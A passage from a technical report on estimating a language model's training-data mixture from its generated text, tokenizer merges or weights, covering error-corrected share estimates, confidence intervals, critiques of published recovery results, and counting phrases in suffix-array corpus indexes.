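Here f is the labeller's output for the genre, and y is 1 if a person assigns the text to that genre and 0 otherwise. The second term is how much the labeller undercounts the genre, or overcounts it if the term is negative.

In the earlier forum example, the labeller finds 19% and the matrix method gives 16.5%. Suppose the analyst picks 400 samples at random, and hand labelling finds 80 forum threads while the labeller finds 76 in the same samples. The labeller's share is one percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate is 20%, which is the true share.

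This method doesn't assume label shift and doesn't need a matrix. It does need the hand-labelled samples to be a random selection that nobody used to train or tune the labeller, and it takes the human labels as correct. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n + s₂²/N)

where s₁² is the variance of y − f over the n hand-labelled samples, and s₂² is the variance of f over the other N samples. With 400 hand-labelled samples and 10,000 others, the interval in this example is ±3.0 points. The hand labels alone would give ±3.9 points, and it would take about 670 of them to match the combined estimate (own calculations). Angelopoulos and colleagues found a larger saving when they estimated the fraction of galaxies with spiral arms. To show that it was above 20%, they needed 189 labelled images with the method and 449 without it.

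For rare genres, the labeller can make the estimate worse. Suppose a genre's true share is 1%, and the labeller recognises 90% of its texts but wrongly assigns 1% of other texts to it. More than half of the texts it assigns to the genre are then mistakes, and the standard error is 0.54 points, compared with 0.50 points using the 400 hand labels alone. A refined version multiplies f by a number λ in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the hand labels alone. With λ at about 0.5, the standard error here is 0.38 points (own calculations), which is still large for a share of 1%.

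The choice between the two methods depends mainly on where the labels come from. The matrix method can use labelled corpus documents, and where sources serve as categories, no one has to label them by hand. Prediction-powered inference needs people to read samples from each model. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the matrix method can work well when its assumption is realistic. They used it to count plankton in 2014 images with error rates from 2013, when plankton made up a different share. Their interval contained the hand-counted share, while the classifier's raw count missed it.

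On the other hand, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, identify conditions under which prediction-powered estimates have strictly lower variance than matrix-type corrections. Fiedler notes that in their simulations this advantage was largest for poor labellers. A reasonable plan is to use the matrix method for the full list of genres and prediction-powered inference for the common ones. If the two estimates differ by more than their errors can explain, the one based on hand-labelled samples is more trustworthy.

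### Confidence intervals

Luo and colleagues report their estimated shares without confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell which differences from the recipe could be due to chance. The usual binomial interval for a percentage is too narrow, because it ignores errors in the confusion matrix. With two categories and one label per text, the standard error is approximately

√[ p̄₁(1 − p̄₁)/N + π₁² C₁₁(1 − C₁₁)/n₁ + π₂² C₂₁(1 − C₂₁)/n₂ ] / (C₁₁ − C₂₁)

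where N is the number of samples, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labelled documents in the two categories. This is a special case of a result by Vaz and colleagues. In the news and forum example, 2,000 samples and 500 labelled documents per category give a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 1.4 if the matrix were known exactly. For the two similar crawls, again with a true split of 80/20, it rises from 11 points to 21 (own calculations). Generating more samples reduces only the first term, so at some point it is better to label more documents.

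With many categories, the bootstrap is easier than a formula. It imitates repeating the whole study by drawing new datasets from the existing one:

1. From the labelled documents in each category, draw the same number at random with replacement, and recompute C.
2. Draw the same number of samples with replacement, and recompute p̄.
3. Solve for the shares.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. For each category, the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

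*Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) explains that the data used to measure the labeller's errors must be resampled along with the new texts, because the estimate depends on both. In the simulations of *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019), bootstrapping the maximum-likelihood estimate gave some of the shortest intervals, and more accurate classifiers shortened them further. Another method, "error adjusted bootstrapping", may fail under label shift, according to the same paper.

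For a representation ratio, each round should also redraw the corpus documents used to estimate the corpus share. It should use the same redrawn matrix to correct both shares, because an error in the matrix often moves them in the same direction. If the samples came from several neutral prompts and the result is meant to apply to neutral prompts in general, the analyst should redraw whole prompts with all their samples. Otherwise the interval will leave out the variation between prompts. For genres with shares near zero, many rounds will give exactly zero, and the percentile interval becomes unreliable. Reporting the unconstrained estimates too, including any negative ones, helps in that case.

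## How closely known training mixtures have been recovered

Some developers publish the proportions of their training data, so researchers can check estimates made from a model's output alone. The best estimates show about 95% agreement with the published proportions, but much of that agreement comes from web pages, which dominate most training mixtures. Estimates for small sources are often wrong by a factor of ten or more.

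### Two small models

The two small models that Mansour and Heckel sampled with random starting tokens come from SlimPajama's developers. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 330 billion tokens. Both were trained on books, GitHub code, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and one was also trained on arXiv papers, Stack Exchange and C4, a filtered subset of Common Crawl.

Apart from the confusion between C4 and Common Crawl, the counts were close to the true shares, but Mansour and Heckel show them only in a chart and call the estimates rough. With 2,048 texts per model, sampling error alone is about one percentage point for a source that makes up half the output (own calculation).

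They also applied a seven-source classifier to texts from the model that had trained on only four sources. The classifier assigned almost no texts to arXiv or Stack Exchange, so it wasn't just spreading texts across every category.

### Scores on eight models

Luo and colleagues ran a larger test on eight open models. Their score, which they call overlap accuracy, measures how much the true and estimated shares overlap. They used the same score to compare prompt styles.

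With six broad categories, the scores were 95.1% for LLaMA-7B, 94.3% for LLaMA-65B, 94.5% for OLMo-1B and 78.9% for Amber-13B. With 17 sources from The Pile, they were 66.0% for Pythia-12B, 63.2% for Pythia-2.8B and 61.9% for GPT-Neo-2.7B. For StarCoder, with 87 programming languages, the score was 30.4%.

The choice of categories affected these scores much more than correcting for classifier error did. When C4 was counted separately from the rest of Common Crawl, OLMo-1B's score fell the most, to 19.5%. If the other estimates stayed the same, more than 90% of the true web share was assigned to the wrong one of these two categories (own calculation).

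Luo and colleagues take the low average error for StarCoder, 1.8 percentage points, as a sign that the method still filters out irrelevant languages. But the average share of the 87 languages is only 1.15%, so the average error is larger than the average share (own calculation). For example, the method estimated Python's share at 27.0%, compared with 9.1% in the recipe.

Luo and colleagues also compare their method with membership inference, a family of tests for whether a particular document was in a model's training data. They ran each test on 5,000 documents per source and used each source's share of the positive results as its estimated share of the training mixture. The best of these baselines scored 48% on OLMo-1B, 46 points below their method.

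This is a very weak comparison because membership tests are not designed to measure proportions, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. If a model had seen all the documents, a perfect test would be positive for every one, and the estimate would be an even split because each source supplied the same number of documents. An even split scores 41.5% on Amber-13B and 52.3% on the Pile models (own calculation). On both Amber-13B and Pythia-12B, seven of the eleven baselines scored within two percentage points of the even split's score.

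### What a plain guess scores

A more demanding baseline is to guess that a model's recipe resembles one that is already public. The table compares Luo and colleagues' scores with three such guesses, which require no samples and no classifier (guesses are own calculations):

| Model | Luo and colleagues | Guess: LLaMA's recipe | Guess: OLMo-1B's recipe | Guess: all web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
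| LLaMA-7B | 95.1% | own recipe | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 90.7% | own recipe | 81.1% |
| Amber-13B | 78.9% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 89.2% | 86.1% | 84.3% | 95.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 86.4% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 76.9% |

For three of the five models, at least one guess beats the method. An analyst wouldn't know in advance which guess to pick, so comparing the method with the best of three is somewhat unfair. But guessing LLaMA's recipe every time does almost as well as the method, averaging 86.8% over the other four models compared with 87.2%.

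The OLMo 3 result matters most because it was a held-out test. Luo and colleagues fixed all their choices on earlier OLMo models before trying this one, so they could not have tuned the method to the answer. Yet copying the OLMo-1B recipe would have scored 1.2 points higher.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Overlap accuracy treats an error of two percentage points the same for a source of 80% as for a source of 2%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recipe to the estimate penalises the same error much more when it misses nearly all of a small source. For OLMo-1B, the divergence is 0.149 nats for the method's estimate and 0.134 for a guess that copies LLaMA's recipe, so the guess is slightly better. For LLaMA-7B, the method beats a guess that copies OLMo-1B's recipe on both measures (own calculations).

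The samples contain information that a fixed guess lacks. Estimates of the share of code in five models' training data put the models in the right order, although most are too high: 41.6% for Amber (actual share 23.3%), 12.9% for OLMo-1B (13.4%), 12.4% for OLMo 3 (7.1%), 8.3% for LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model (4.5%) and 7.1% for OLMo 2 (2.1%). An analyst could therefore learn from samples that Amber trained on an unusual amount of code, which they could not have learned from a copied recipe.

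### Small sources

The representation ratios, here the estimated share divided by the published one, look much worse than the overlap scores (own calculations):

| Source | LLaMA-7B | OLMo-1B | Amber-13B | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| GitHub | 1.85 | 0.96 | 1.78 | 3.36 | 1.75 |
| Books | 1.00 | 4.6 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 1.24 | 20 | 2.6 | 28 | 208 |
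| arXiv | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 9.8 | 0.15 |

arXiv papers made up 2.3% of OLMo-1B's training data and Stack Exchange posts made up 2.9%, but the method's estimates were 0.09% and 0.08%. An estimate that counted both sources as web pages but was otherwise correct would score 94.8%, slightly more than the method's actual score.

The Wikipedia estimates barely depend on how much Wikipedia a model trained on. They range from 2.0% to 8.3%, while the published shares range from 0.04% to 4.5%. OLMo 3 has both the lowest published share and the highest estimate. This supports the explanation that the classifier mislabels other encyclopedic prose as Wikipedia.

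A near-zero estimate is also hard to interpret. Mansour and Heckel found almost no arXiv text in samples from a model that had never trained on arXiv, but Luo and colleagues also found almost none in samples from LLaMA and OLMo-1B, which had. The prompts may explain part of the difference. A random token can start the model in the middle of a scientific paper, while an arXiv paper's LaTeX source is an unlikely continuation of a neutral prompt in everyday English.

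These ratios therefore can't show whether a model over- or under-produces a small source. The units, the classifier and the prompts all contribute error, and the published estimates don't separate their effects.

### Mixtures chosen for the test

Published recipes can be incomplete or hard to match to a classifier's categories. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on three mixtures of their own, using seven sources. They used the same estimation method for all three mixtures.

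| Mixture | Common Crawl and C4 | Books | Other sources | Luo and colleagues | Guess: even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 75% | 2% | 23% | 87.5% | 53.6% |
| Balanced | 40% | 20% | 40% | 75.6% | 82.9% |
| Book-heavy | 10% | 70% | 20% | 50.2% | 44.3% |

The even-split scores are this report's own calculations. The web-heavy result is the most convincing recovery in the study, because the method beat an even split by 34 points even though the recipe kept Common Crawl and C4 separate. It is also hard to reconcile with the collapse that Luo and colleagues saw when they separated those two sources in larger models.

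For the book-heavy model, a score of 50.2% means that the estimate for books was between 20% and 50%, although books supplied 70% of the training text (own calculation). Luo and colleagues attribute the low score to overlap between categories. Book length may also contribute, because books would be only about 1% of the documents in this mixture if document sizes were like those in The Pile (own calculation). The estimate therefore falls between books' share of the tokens and their likely share of the documents.

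Luo and colleagues also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens with text from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether models produce toxic text. The estimated shares were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. They are in the right order, which supports the proposed use of the estimates to decide which models to examine more closely.

The reported accuracy of 97% to 98% overstates the precision of the result, since an estimate of zero would have scored 95% in the 5% case. All three estimates were also two to three points too high, which could mean that the classifier labels some harmless text as toxic. Testing a model with no added toxic text would have helped check this, but Luo and colleagues report no such test.

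All these scores compare the output with a single mixture for all of training. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe methods that change the proportions during training, in which case the average mixture may not match the data at any particular stage. When Luo and colleagues applied their method to saved checkpoints, the error for OLMo-1B was fairly steady, while the error for Amber fluctuated widely before falling near the end. They suggest that Amber's developers may have introduced data in stages.

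### Pythia, source by source

The Pile is well suited to testing whether document length explains the errors, because Gao and colleagues give the average document size for every source. The table compares Luo and colleagues' estimates for Pythia-12B with each source's share of the text and of the documents. The document shares were calculated for this report and count repetitions. The web row combines Pile-CC with OpenWebText2, because the published 34.05% is too large for Pile-CC alone. The calculation leaves out four book and subtitle sources that had no category in the test.

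| Source | Share of text in recipe | Share of documents | Estimate for Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 34.05% | 40.3% | 48.74% |
| PubMed Central | 16.69% | 2.8% | 4.71% |
| arXiv | 10.38% | 1.1% | 8.17% |
| GitHub | 8.80% | 8.6% | 18.21% |
| FreeLaw | 7.09% | 2.4% | 0.84% |
| Stack Exchange | 5.95% | 14.1% | 1.11% |
| PubMed Abstracts | 3.56% | 14.0% | 0.91% |
| Project Gutenberg | 2.51% | 0.03% | 0.07% |
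| Wikipedia | 1.77% | 8.2% | 0.97% |
| NIH grant abstracts | 0.35% | 0.9% | 7.54% |

Document length can explain why the estimates for PubMed Central and Gutenberg are far below their shares of the text, since both sources consist of long documents. It also accounts for most of the shortfall in the estimate for FreeLaw's court opinions, although that estimate is still only a third of their share of documents.

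The conversion increases the error for short documents. Stack Exchange posts and PubMed abstracts each make up about 14% of documents, but the estimate for each is about 1%. The estimate for ArXiv is close to its share of the text but seven times its share of documents. Overall, the estimates overlap 66.0% with the shares of text and 62.3% with the shares of documents (own calculation).

It isn't clear whether token shares or document shares should fit better here, because Luo and colleagues used neutral prompts, which are not real document openings, and Pythia's training data may have had no markers between documents. For OLMo 3, document shares fit better. If we group its sources into web pages, code, academic text and Wikipedia, the estimate overlaps about 86% with the token shares of its main training mixture and 91% with the document shares (own calculation).

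A different problem affects grant abstracts, which make up 0.35% of the recipe but are estimated at between 6% and 7.5% for all three Pile models. The classifier may have confused them with PubMed abstracts, since both are short summaries of mostly biomedical research. Merging both categories with PubMed Central gives an estimate of 13.2%, which is much closer to the combined document share of 17.7% (own calculation).

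GPT-Neo-2.7B was also trained on The Pile. Its estimated mixture overlaps 78% with Pythia-12B's, but each overlaps only 62% to 66% with the recipe (own calculation). This suggests that many of the errors come from something the two tests share, such as the classifier or the prompts. However, the estimated share of code was 18.2% for Pythia-12B and only 4.2% for GPT-Neo-2.7B. Both models had the same recipe, so the estimate is inaccurate for at least one of them, and probably both.

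### Inferring the mixture from a tokenizer

Researchers can also estimate a training mixture without samples by using the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers build most tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single bytes, merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in its training text into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore records which pairs were common in that text.

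Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this order to work out the proportions of different kinds of text. They take a sample of each kind, such as English and code, and replay the tokenizer's merges on it. At every step, the pair that the tokenizer merged must have been at least as common as any other pair p:

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

Here αᵢ is the share of category i in the tokenizer's training text, cᵢ(m) is how often the merged pair occurs in a fixed amount of text from that category, and cᵢ(p) is the same count for the competing pair.

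As an invented example, suppose a tokenizer was trained only on English and code. The pair "th" occurs 300 times in the English sample and 60 times in the code sample. A semicolon followed by a line break never occurs in the English sample and occurs 400 times in the code sample. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, English must make up at least 53% of the training text. If it merged the semicolon pair next, ahead of "in", which occurs 220 times in the English sample and 110 times in the code sample, English can make up at most 57%. Thousands of such inequalities can narrow the range much further.

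The samples aren't the exact text that the tokenizer trained on, so some of the inequalities conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore use linear programming to find the shares that violate the inequalities by the smallest total amount.

The method is very accurate when the samples come from the same distribution as the training text. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of English text and code, including books, web pages and Wikipedia, it was about 1.3 points, compared with 20 for random guessing (own conversions from the reported squared errors). English books and web pages share most of their vocabulary, so the merges distinguish them less clearly than they do different languages. In a test with ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points when the samples came from Wikipedia but the tokenizer had trained on web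 pages (own conversion).

The main weakness of estimating a training mixture from a tokenizer is that the tokenizer's training text may differ from the model's. LLaMA's published recipe contains 82% web text and 4.5% books, but Hayase and colleagues estimated 11.3% web text and 23.1% books from its tokenizer. They suggest that the developers trained the tokenizer on a different mixture with more books, which have a more standard vocabulary.

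Luo and colleagues estimated that books made up 4.47% of LLaMA-7B's output, almost exactly their published share of the training data. Dividing this output figure by the tokenizer-based estimate of the training share would give a representation ratio of 0.19 (own calculation), wrongly suggesting that the model produced books at about a fifth of their training share.

Developers also reuse tokenizers. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer was trained on The Pile with some sources repeated, and the OLMo and DCLM projects later used it for models trained on other data. Llama 3's developers took 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744, so Hayase and colleagues could study the developers' own data only through the added merges. They estimated that 48.5% of the text used to learn those merges was not English. This suggests that the developers extended the tokenizer mainly for other languages,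 but the figure isn't an estimate of Llama 3's training mixture.

Some methods don't need the full merge list. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, use only the vocabulary and its numbering, which usually follows the order of the merges. They learn how token numbers relate to frequencies in known corpora, then apply that relationship to a tokenizer whose training text is unknown. Their best relative error for category shares was about 3%. When the known text came from only one domain, errors for single tokens were often much larger, averaging 8% to 24% depending on the domain. They acknowledge that tokenizers and models may train on different corpora.

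According to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), a model doesn't need the merge list to process text, so developers could withhold it and future tokenizers may reveal less. However, *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports that rare tokens are the best evidence of whether a particular dataset was in a tokenizer's training text, and that randomising the merge order does little to hide this. Estimating the dataset's share of that text is a separate task from detecting its presence.

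### Data Proportion Detection

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, return to generated text but add a theoretical step between the output and the recipe. They start from a published "data mixing law", which predicts a model's loss on category i from its training proportions αⱼ:

lossᵢ ≈ cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ αⱼ)

The constants cᵢ, kᵢ and tᵢⱼ describe how training on each category affects the loss on the others. Liang and colleagues convert each category's share of the output into a loss, then solve these equations for the training proportions.

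The conversion wrongly sets a category's share of the output equal to e^(−loss), where the loss is the model's average loss on text from that category. A category's share is the total probability of all its texts, while the loss reflects the probability of one typical text. If a model had an average loss of 1 nat on each of six categories, the formula would give each a share of 37%, for a total of 221% (own calculation). The method also needs the constants for the model under study, which researchers normally estimate by training many models on different mixtures.

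Liang and colleagues had no such constants, so their experiment doesn't test the conversion or the equations. They generated 100,000 texts from the start marker of MAP-NEO 7B, an open base model, at temperature 1 without top-k truncation. They used a fine-tuned language model to sort the texts into categories and took the uncorrected counts as the estimate. In practice, this is Mansour and Heckel's approach with many more samples and a different way of starting the text.

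The estimates were accurate for Common Crawl and code, the two large categories, and inaccurate for the rest. Liang and colleagues attribute the inaccuracy to messy output and to the classifier, which was just over 90% accurate. Classification errors at that rate could easily distort the small categories, however many samples are drawn. For example, if the classifier mislabelled 10% of a source that made up half the output, it would add five percentage points to the other categories' combined share (own calculation).

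### Predicting the mixture from a model's weights

In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained many tiny language models, with 90,000 to 150,000 parameters each, on different mixtures of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. They then trained a second neural network to predict the proportions in each model's mixture from its weights, without using any generated text.

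The better network's average error was about 12 percentage points per source. If the mixtures were drawn uniformly at random, guessing one third for each source would give an average error of 19.75 points (own calculation). The simplest baseline, which ignores the structure of the language model, had an error of 19.74 points, so it probably learned nothing useful. The better network clearly extracts some information from the weights, but its error is still large given that there are only three sources and they are very different. The approach also requires many similar models with known mixtures, which would be extremely expensive to create at billions of parameters each.

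## Counting phrases in searchable training corpora

Counting phrases avoids using the classifier, which is least reliable for small categories. Some phrases, such as "preheat the oven to", occur mostly in one kind of text, and a corpus index can count them across trillions of tokens. If such a phrase is much more common in a model's samples than in its training corpus, the model may be over-producing that kind of text.

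### How a suffix array finds a phrase

Reading through a whole corpus for every phrase would take far too long. A suffix array avoids this by sorting the text once, in advance. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end, so "to be or not to be" has six suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order, they are:

| Row | Suffix | Starts at word | Word just before it |
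|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | be | 6 | to |
| 2 | be or not to be | 2 | to |
| 3 | not to be | 4 | or |
| 4 | or not to be | 3 | be |
| 5 | to be | 5 | not |
| 6 | to be or not to be | 1 | (start of text) |

Each occurrence of a phrase is the start of a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other. To count "to be", the program looks near the middle of the list and finds "or not to be", which comes before "to be" alphabetically, so it can ignore the first four rows. It keeps halving the list until it finds the first and last rows that begin with "to be". These are rows 5 and 6, so the count is 2. For 1.4 trillion suffixes, finding each end takes about 40 halvings (own calculation). The array stores only the starting position of each suffix, because the program can look up the words in the text.

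*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes several open corpora with suffix arrays. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for a starting position. Indexing RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one large machine. Counting a phrase of any length in RedPajama then takes under 20 milliseconds on average.

### A smaller index

Seven bytes per token is more than the text itself takes up. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more compact structure called an FM-index. It keeps the last column of the table above, which holds the item just before each suffix, but only every 32nd starting position. The column compresses well because suffixes that begin alike often have the same item before them.

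The program counts a phrase by working backwards from its end. For "not to be", it starts with the rows that begin with "be", which are rows 1 and 2. Both have "to" in the last column, so "to be" occurs twice. The program then uses running totals stored with the column to find the rows that begin with "to be", which are rows 5 and 6. Only row 5 has "not" in the last column, so "not to be" occurs once.

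The resulting index is 44% of the size of the text, or 0.59 terabytes for The Pile, compared with about 2.7 terabytes for infini-gram's index (own conversion). But it is slow to search, taking up to 0.4 seconds for short queries and 25 seconds for a 1,000-character query in DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 17 terabytes.

### Tools that return something other than a count

Both infini-gram programs count the occurrences of a phrase and can retrieve the documents that contain it. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) offers a search tool that also counts the documents containing a phrase. The document count is often more useful, because a single page can repeat a phrase fifty times. Elazar and colleagues also scanned ten corpora in full for statistics such as document lengths, exact duplicates and the most common ten-token sequences.

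*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's output instead of a phrase. It finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long or contain rare tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each. This took about 4.5 seconds for an average response of 458 tokens. OLMoTrace is good for seeing where a model may have picked up some wording, but it is unsuitable for measuring how common anything is because it deliberately favors unusual stretches.

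### Which corpora are searchable

The public indexes cover older open models better than current ones. In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* listed the following corpora, among others (token counts use the Llama 2 tokenizer, except for Dolma 3 Mix):

| Corpus | Tokens | Model trained on it | In infini-gram | In infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.20 trillion | T5 | yes | no |
| The Pile | 0.38 trillion | Pythia | yes | yes |
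| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion | RedPajama-INCITE | yes | no |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.60 trillion | an early OLMo | yes | no |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.34 trillion | OLMo 2 (as part of its mix) | yes | yes |
| OLMo 2 pretraining mix | 4.58 trillion | OLMo 2 | yes | no |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion | OLMo 3 | no | no |

In July 2026, infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* also listed Common Crawl's seven monthly crawls from January to July 2025. Neither list included OLMo 3's data. Two families of open models came out after both lists. An Abu Dhabi institute released K2 Horizon with its training data in September 2026, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. The developers of OLMo announced Olmicro, a set of small base models, on November 30, 2026, in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*.

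OLMoTrace works with OLMo 3, so its developers must have an index of the data, but the public tool traces chat responses and does not count phrases. To count phrases in Dolma 3 Mix, the analyst can build an index with infini-gram's *Python Package*, which accepts any corpus. Indexing the full mix would take about 41 terabytes of disk space at 7 bytes per token. A random sample of 10 billion tokens would take only 70 gigabytes and would contain about 1,000 occurrences of a phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens (own calculations). Ettinger and colleagues also provide smaller versions of their datasets, starting at several billion tokens.

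The choice of index can change the result considerably. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 1.70 times per million tokens in RedPajama and 0.74 times in DCLM-baseline (own calculations from the counts in the two programs' documentation). A model that produced it 1.2 times per million would seem to underuse it relative to RedPajama and overuse it relative to DCLM-baseline. Reports should also name the index, because indexes can disappear. Infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) gave users nine days' notice that the index of Dolma 1.6 would be deprecated in favour of version 1.7.

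### Comparing the rates

The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose the marker phrases and fix the rules for counting them.
2. Count each phrase in the corpus and convert the count to a rate per million tokens.
3. Multiply the rate by the number of sampled tokens, in millions, to get the expected count.
4. Count the phrase in the samples by the same rules, and compare.

Suppose a phrase occurs 12 times per million tokens in the corpus, and 10,000 samples average 200 tokens each. A model that matches the corpus should produce the phrase about 24 times in those 2 million tokens. If the occurrences are independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 5. A count of 40 would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. Such a model would produce 40 or more in only about one of 580 such experiments, so the excess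 is unlikely to be due to chance. The phrase would be 1.67 times as frequent in the samples as in the corpus (40/24), with a 95% interval from 1.19 to 2.27 (own calculations).

These samples are too small to test a phrase that occurs 0.1 times per million tokens. The expected count is 0.2, so the samples would contain no occurrences 82% of the time even if the model matched the corpus. If the model produced the phrase at five times the corpus rate, the analyst would still find none 37% of the time.

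The table shows how many sampled tokens are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of a given size (own calculations). A detection is an observed excess of at least three standard deviations.

| True ratio | Expected count needed | Sampled tokens needed at 12 per million | Sampled tokens needed at 0.1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1.5 million | 180 million |
| 1.5 | 65 | 5.4 million | 650 million |
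| 1.2 | 380 | 32 million | 3.8 billion |

Pooling rare phrases raises the expected count. If 200 recipe phrases each occur 0.1 times per million tokens, together they occur 20 times per million, so we would expect 40 occurrences in 2 million tokens.

The Poisson calculation understates the random variation when a phrase tends to recur within a text. If every text that used the phrase used it three times, the 24 expected occurrences would come from only eight texts. The standard deviation would rise to 8.5, and a count of 40 would be less than two standard deviations above the expected 24 (own calculation). Counting the texts that contain the phrase, in both the samples and the corpus, solves this problem.

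A less obvious problem is that phrase rates from a full index depend on each genre's share of tokens, while rates in the samples depend on its share of documents. Court opinions make up 6.12% of The Pile's tokens but 2.4% of its documents. If every sample and document were cut to the same length, a perfect model's samples would contain legal phrases at about 40% of the rate in the index (own calculation, assuming that the phrases are spread evenly through each opinion). Phrases that tend to come at the end of a page would be even rarer in the samples.

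Counting common phrases in random corpus documents, cut to the length of the samples, therefore works better. 250,000 such documents averaging 400 tokens each would contain about 1,200 occurrences of the phrase in the example, enough to measure its rate to within about 3%. The full index is still useful for rarer phrases, for finding out what a phrase indicates, and for detecting copied text.

### Choosing the phrases

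The analyst should choose the phrases before reading the samples. Suppose the analyst instead searches the samples for phrases that seem too common, among 10,000 candidates that each have an expected count of 24. Even if the model matched the corpus perfectly, about 17 candidates would occur 40 times or more by chance (own calculation), and testing those 17 on the same samples would seem to confirm that the model overuses them.

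The labelled corpus documents are a good place to find candidate phrases. The analyst can split them at random into two halves, use one half to list phrases that are, say, at least 20 times as common in the target genre as elsewhere, and check which of these differences also appear in the other half. The analyst then fixes the list before counting the phrases in the samples. If reading the samples suggests another phrase, the analyst needs to test it on a fresh batch.

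With 50 phrases, some results will look significant by chance, so each phrase needs a stricter threshold, such as 0.1% instead of 5%. The count of 40 in the example would narrowly miss the 0.1% threshold. One pooled count for the whole genre doesn't need this adjustment and is usually more informative.

Next, the analyst needs to retrieve perhaps 100 documents containing each phrase and label them by genre to find out what the phrase indicates. The analyst should choose these documents at random, because a suffix array sorts matches by the words that follow the phrase. The first 100 matches for "preheat the oven to" might all continue with the same temperature, and many could be copies of a single page. Infini-gram gives the range of matching rows, so the analyst can draw random row numbers from that range.

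The labels also show how much a phrase's count changes when the amount of text in a genre changes. Doubling the number of recipes multiplies a phrase's count by 1.8 if 80% of its occurrences are in recipes, but by only 1.3 if 30% are (own calculations). Detecting the doubling from the second phrase would take far more samples.

The count can also rise because a model uses a genre's stock phrases more often than people do. "Preheat the oven to" would then become more common without any more recipes. To check for this, the analyst can count the phrase only in texts labelled as recipes, in both the samples and the corpus. If the rate per recipe is higher in the samples, style explains at least part of the rise.

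### What can distort a count

#### Spelling and tokenization

Infini-gram splits a query into tokens and matches only those tokens. According to its documentation, a search for "a" counts the times "a" occurs as a token at the start of a word, not every occurrence of the letter. The same words can be split into different tokens after a line break or a quotation mark, and a query for one version misses the others. Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by matching characters, but it is case-sensitive. With either tool, the analyst should list the likely variants and add up their counts.

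The analyst has to process the samples the same way as the corpus. If the corpus index uses the Llama 2 tokenizer, the analyst should convert the samples to Llama 2 tokens before counting. Otherwise the two rates per million tokens will be in different units.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that can find variants the analyst didn't think of. It allows for similar, added or missing words, and searches 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text in under 0.3 seconds. The tool is better for finding variants than for counting them, because its similarity measure is loose. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity score of about 0.62 out of 1.

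Counts for queries that combine phrases can be badly wrong. When a user searches for two phrases near each other and one of them has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram by default estimates the count from a subset. In an example from its documentation, the estimate for "this" near "that" is 982,128, while the exact count is 480,107. The program marks such results as approximate, and users who run it on their own machine can raise the limit.

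#### Boilerplate and duplicated pages

Some of the most common phrases in a corpus come from website software. Elazar and colleagues found that one of the most frequent ten-token sequences in C4 is a full stop followed by "You can follow any responses to this entry through". The phrase suggests a blog, but blogging software adds it below the post, so a 500-token sample might end before reaching it. Developers may also have removed such text before training. Its absence from the samples would therefore be only weak evidence that the model writes too few blog posts.

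Duplicates cause a similar problem. If thousands of copies of one page supply a third of a phrase's occurrences, the count in the samples may depend mostly on how well the model memorised that page. Such copies will usually show up among the 100 retrieved documents. It is best to drop the phrase, since removing the duplicates only from the corpus count would make that count differ from the text the model was trained on.

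#### Differences between the index and the training data

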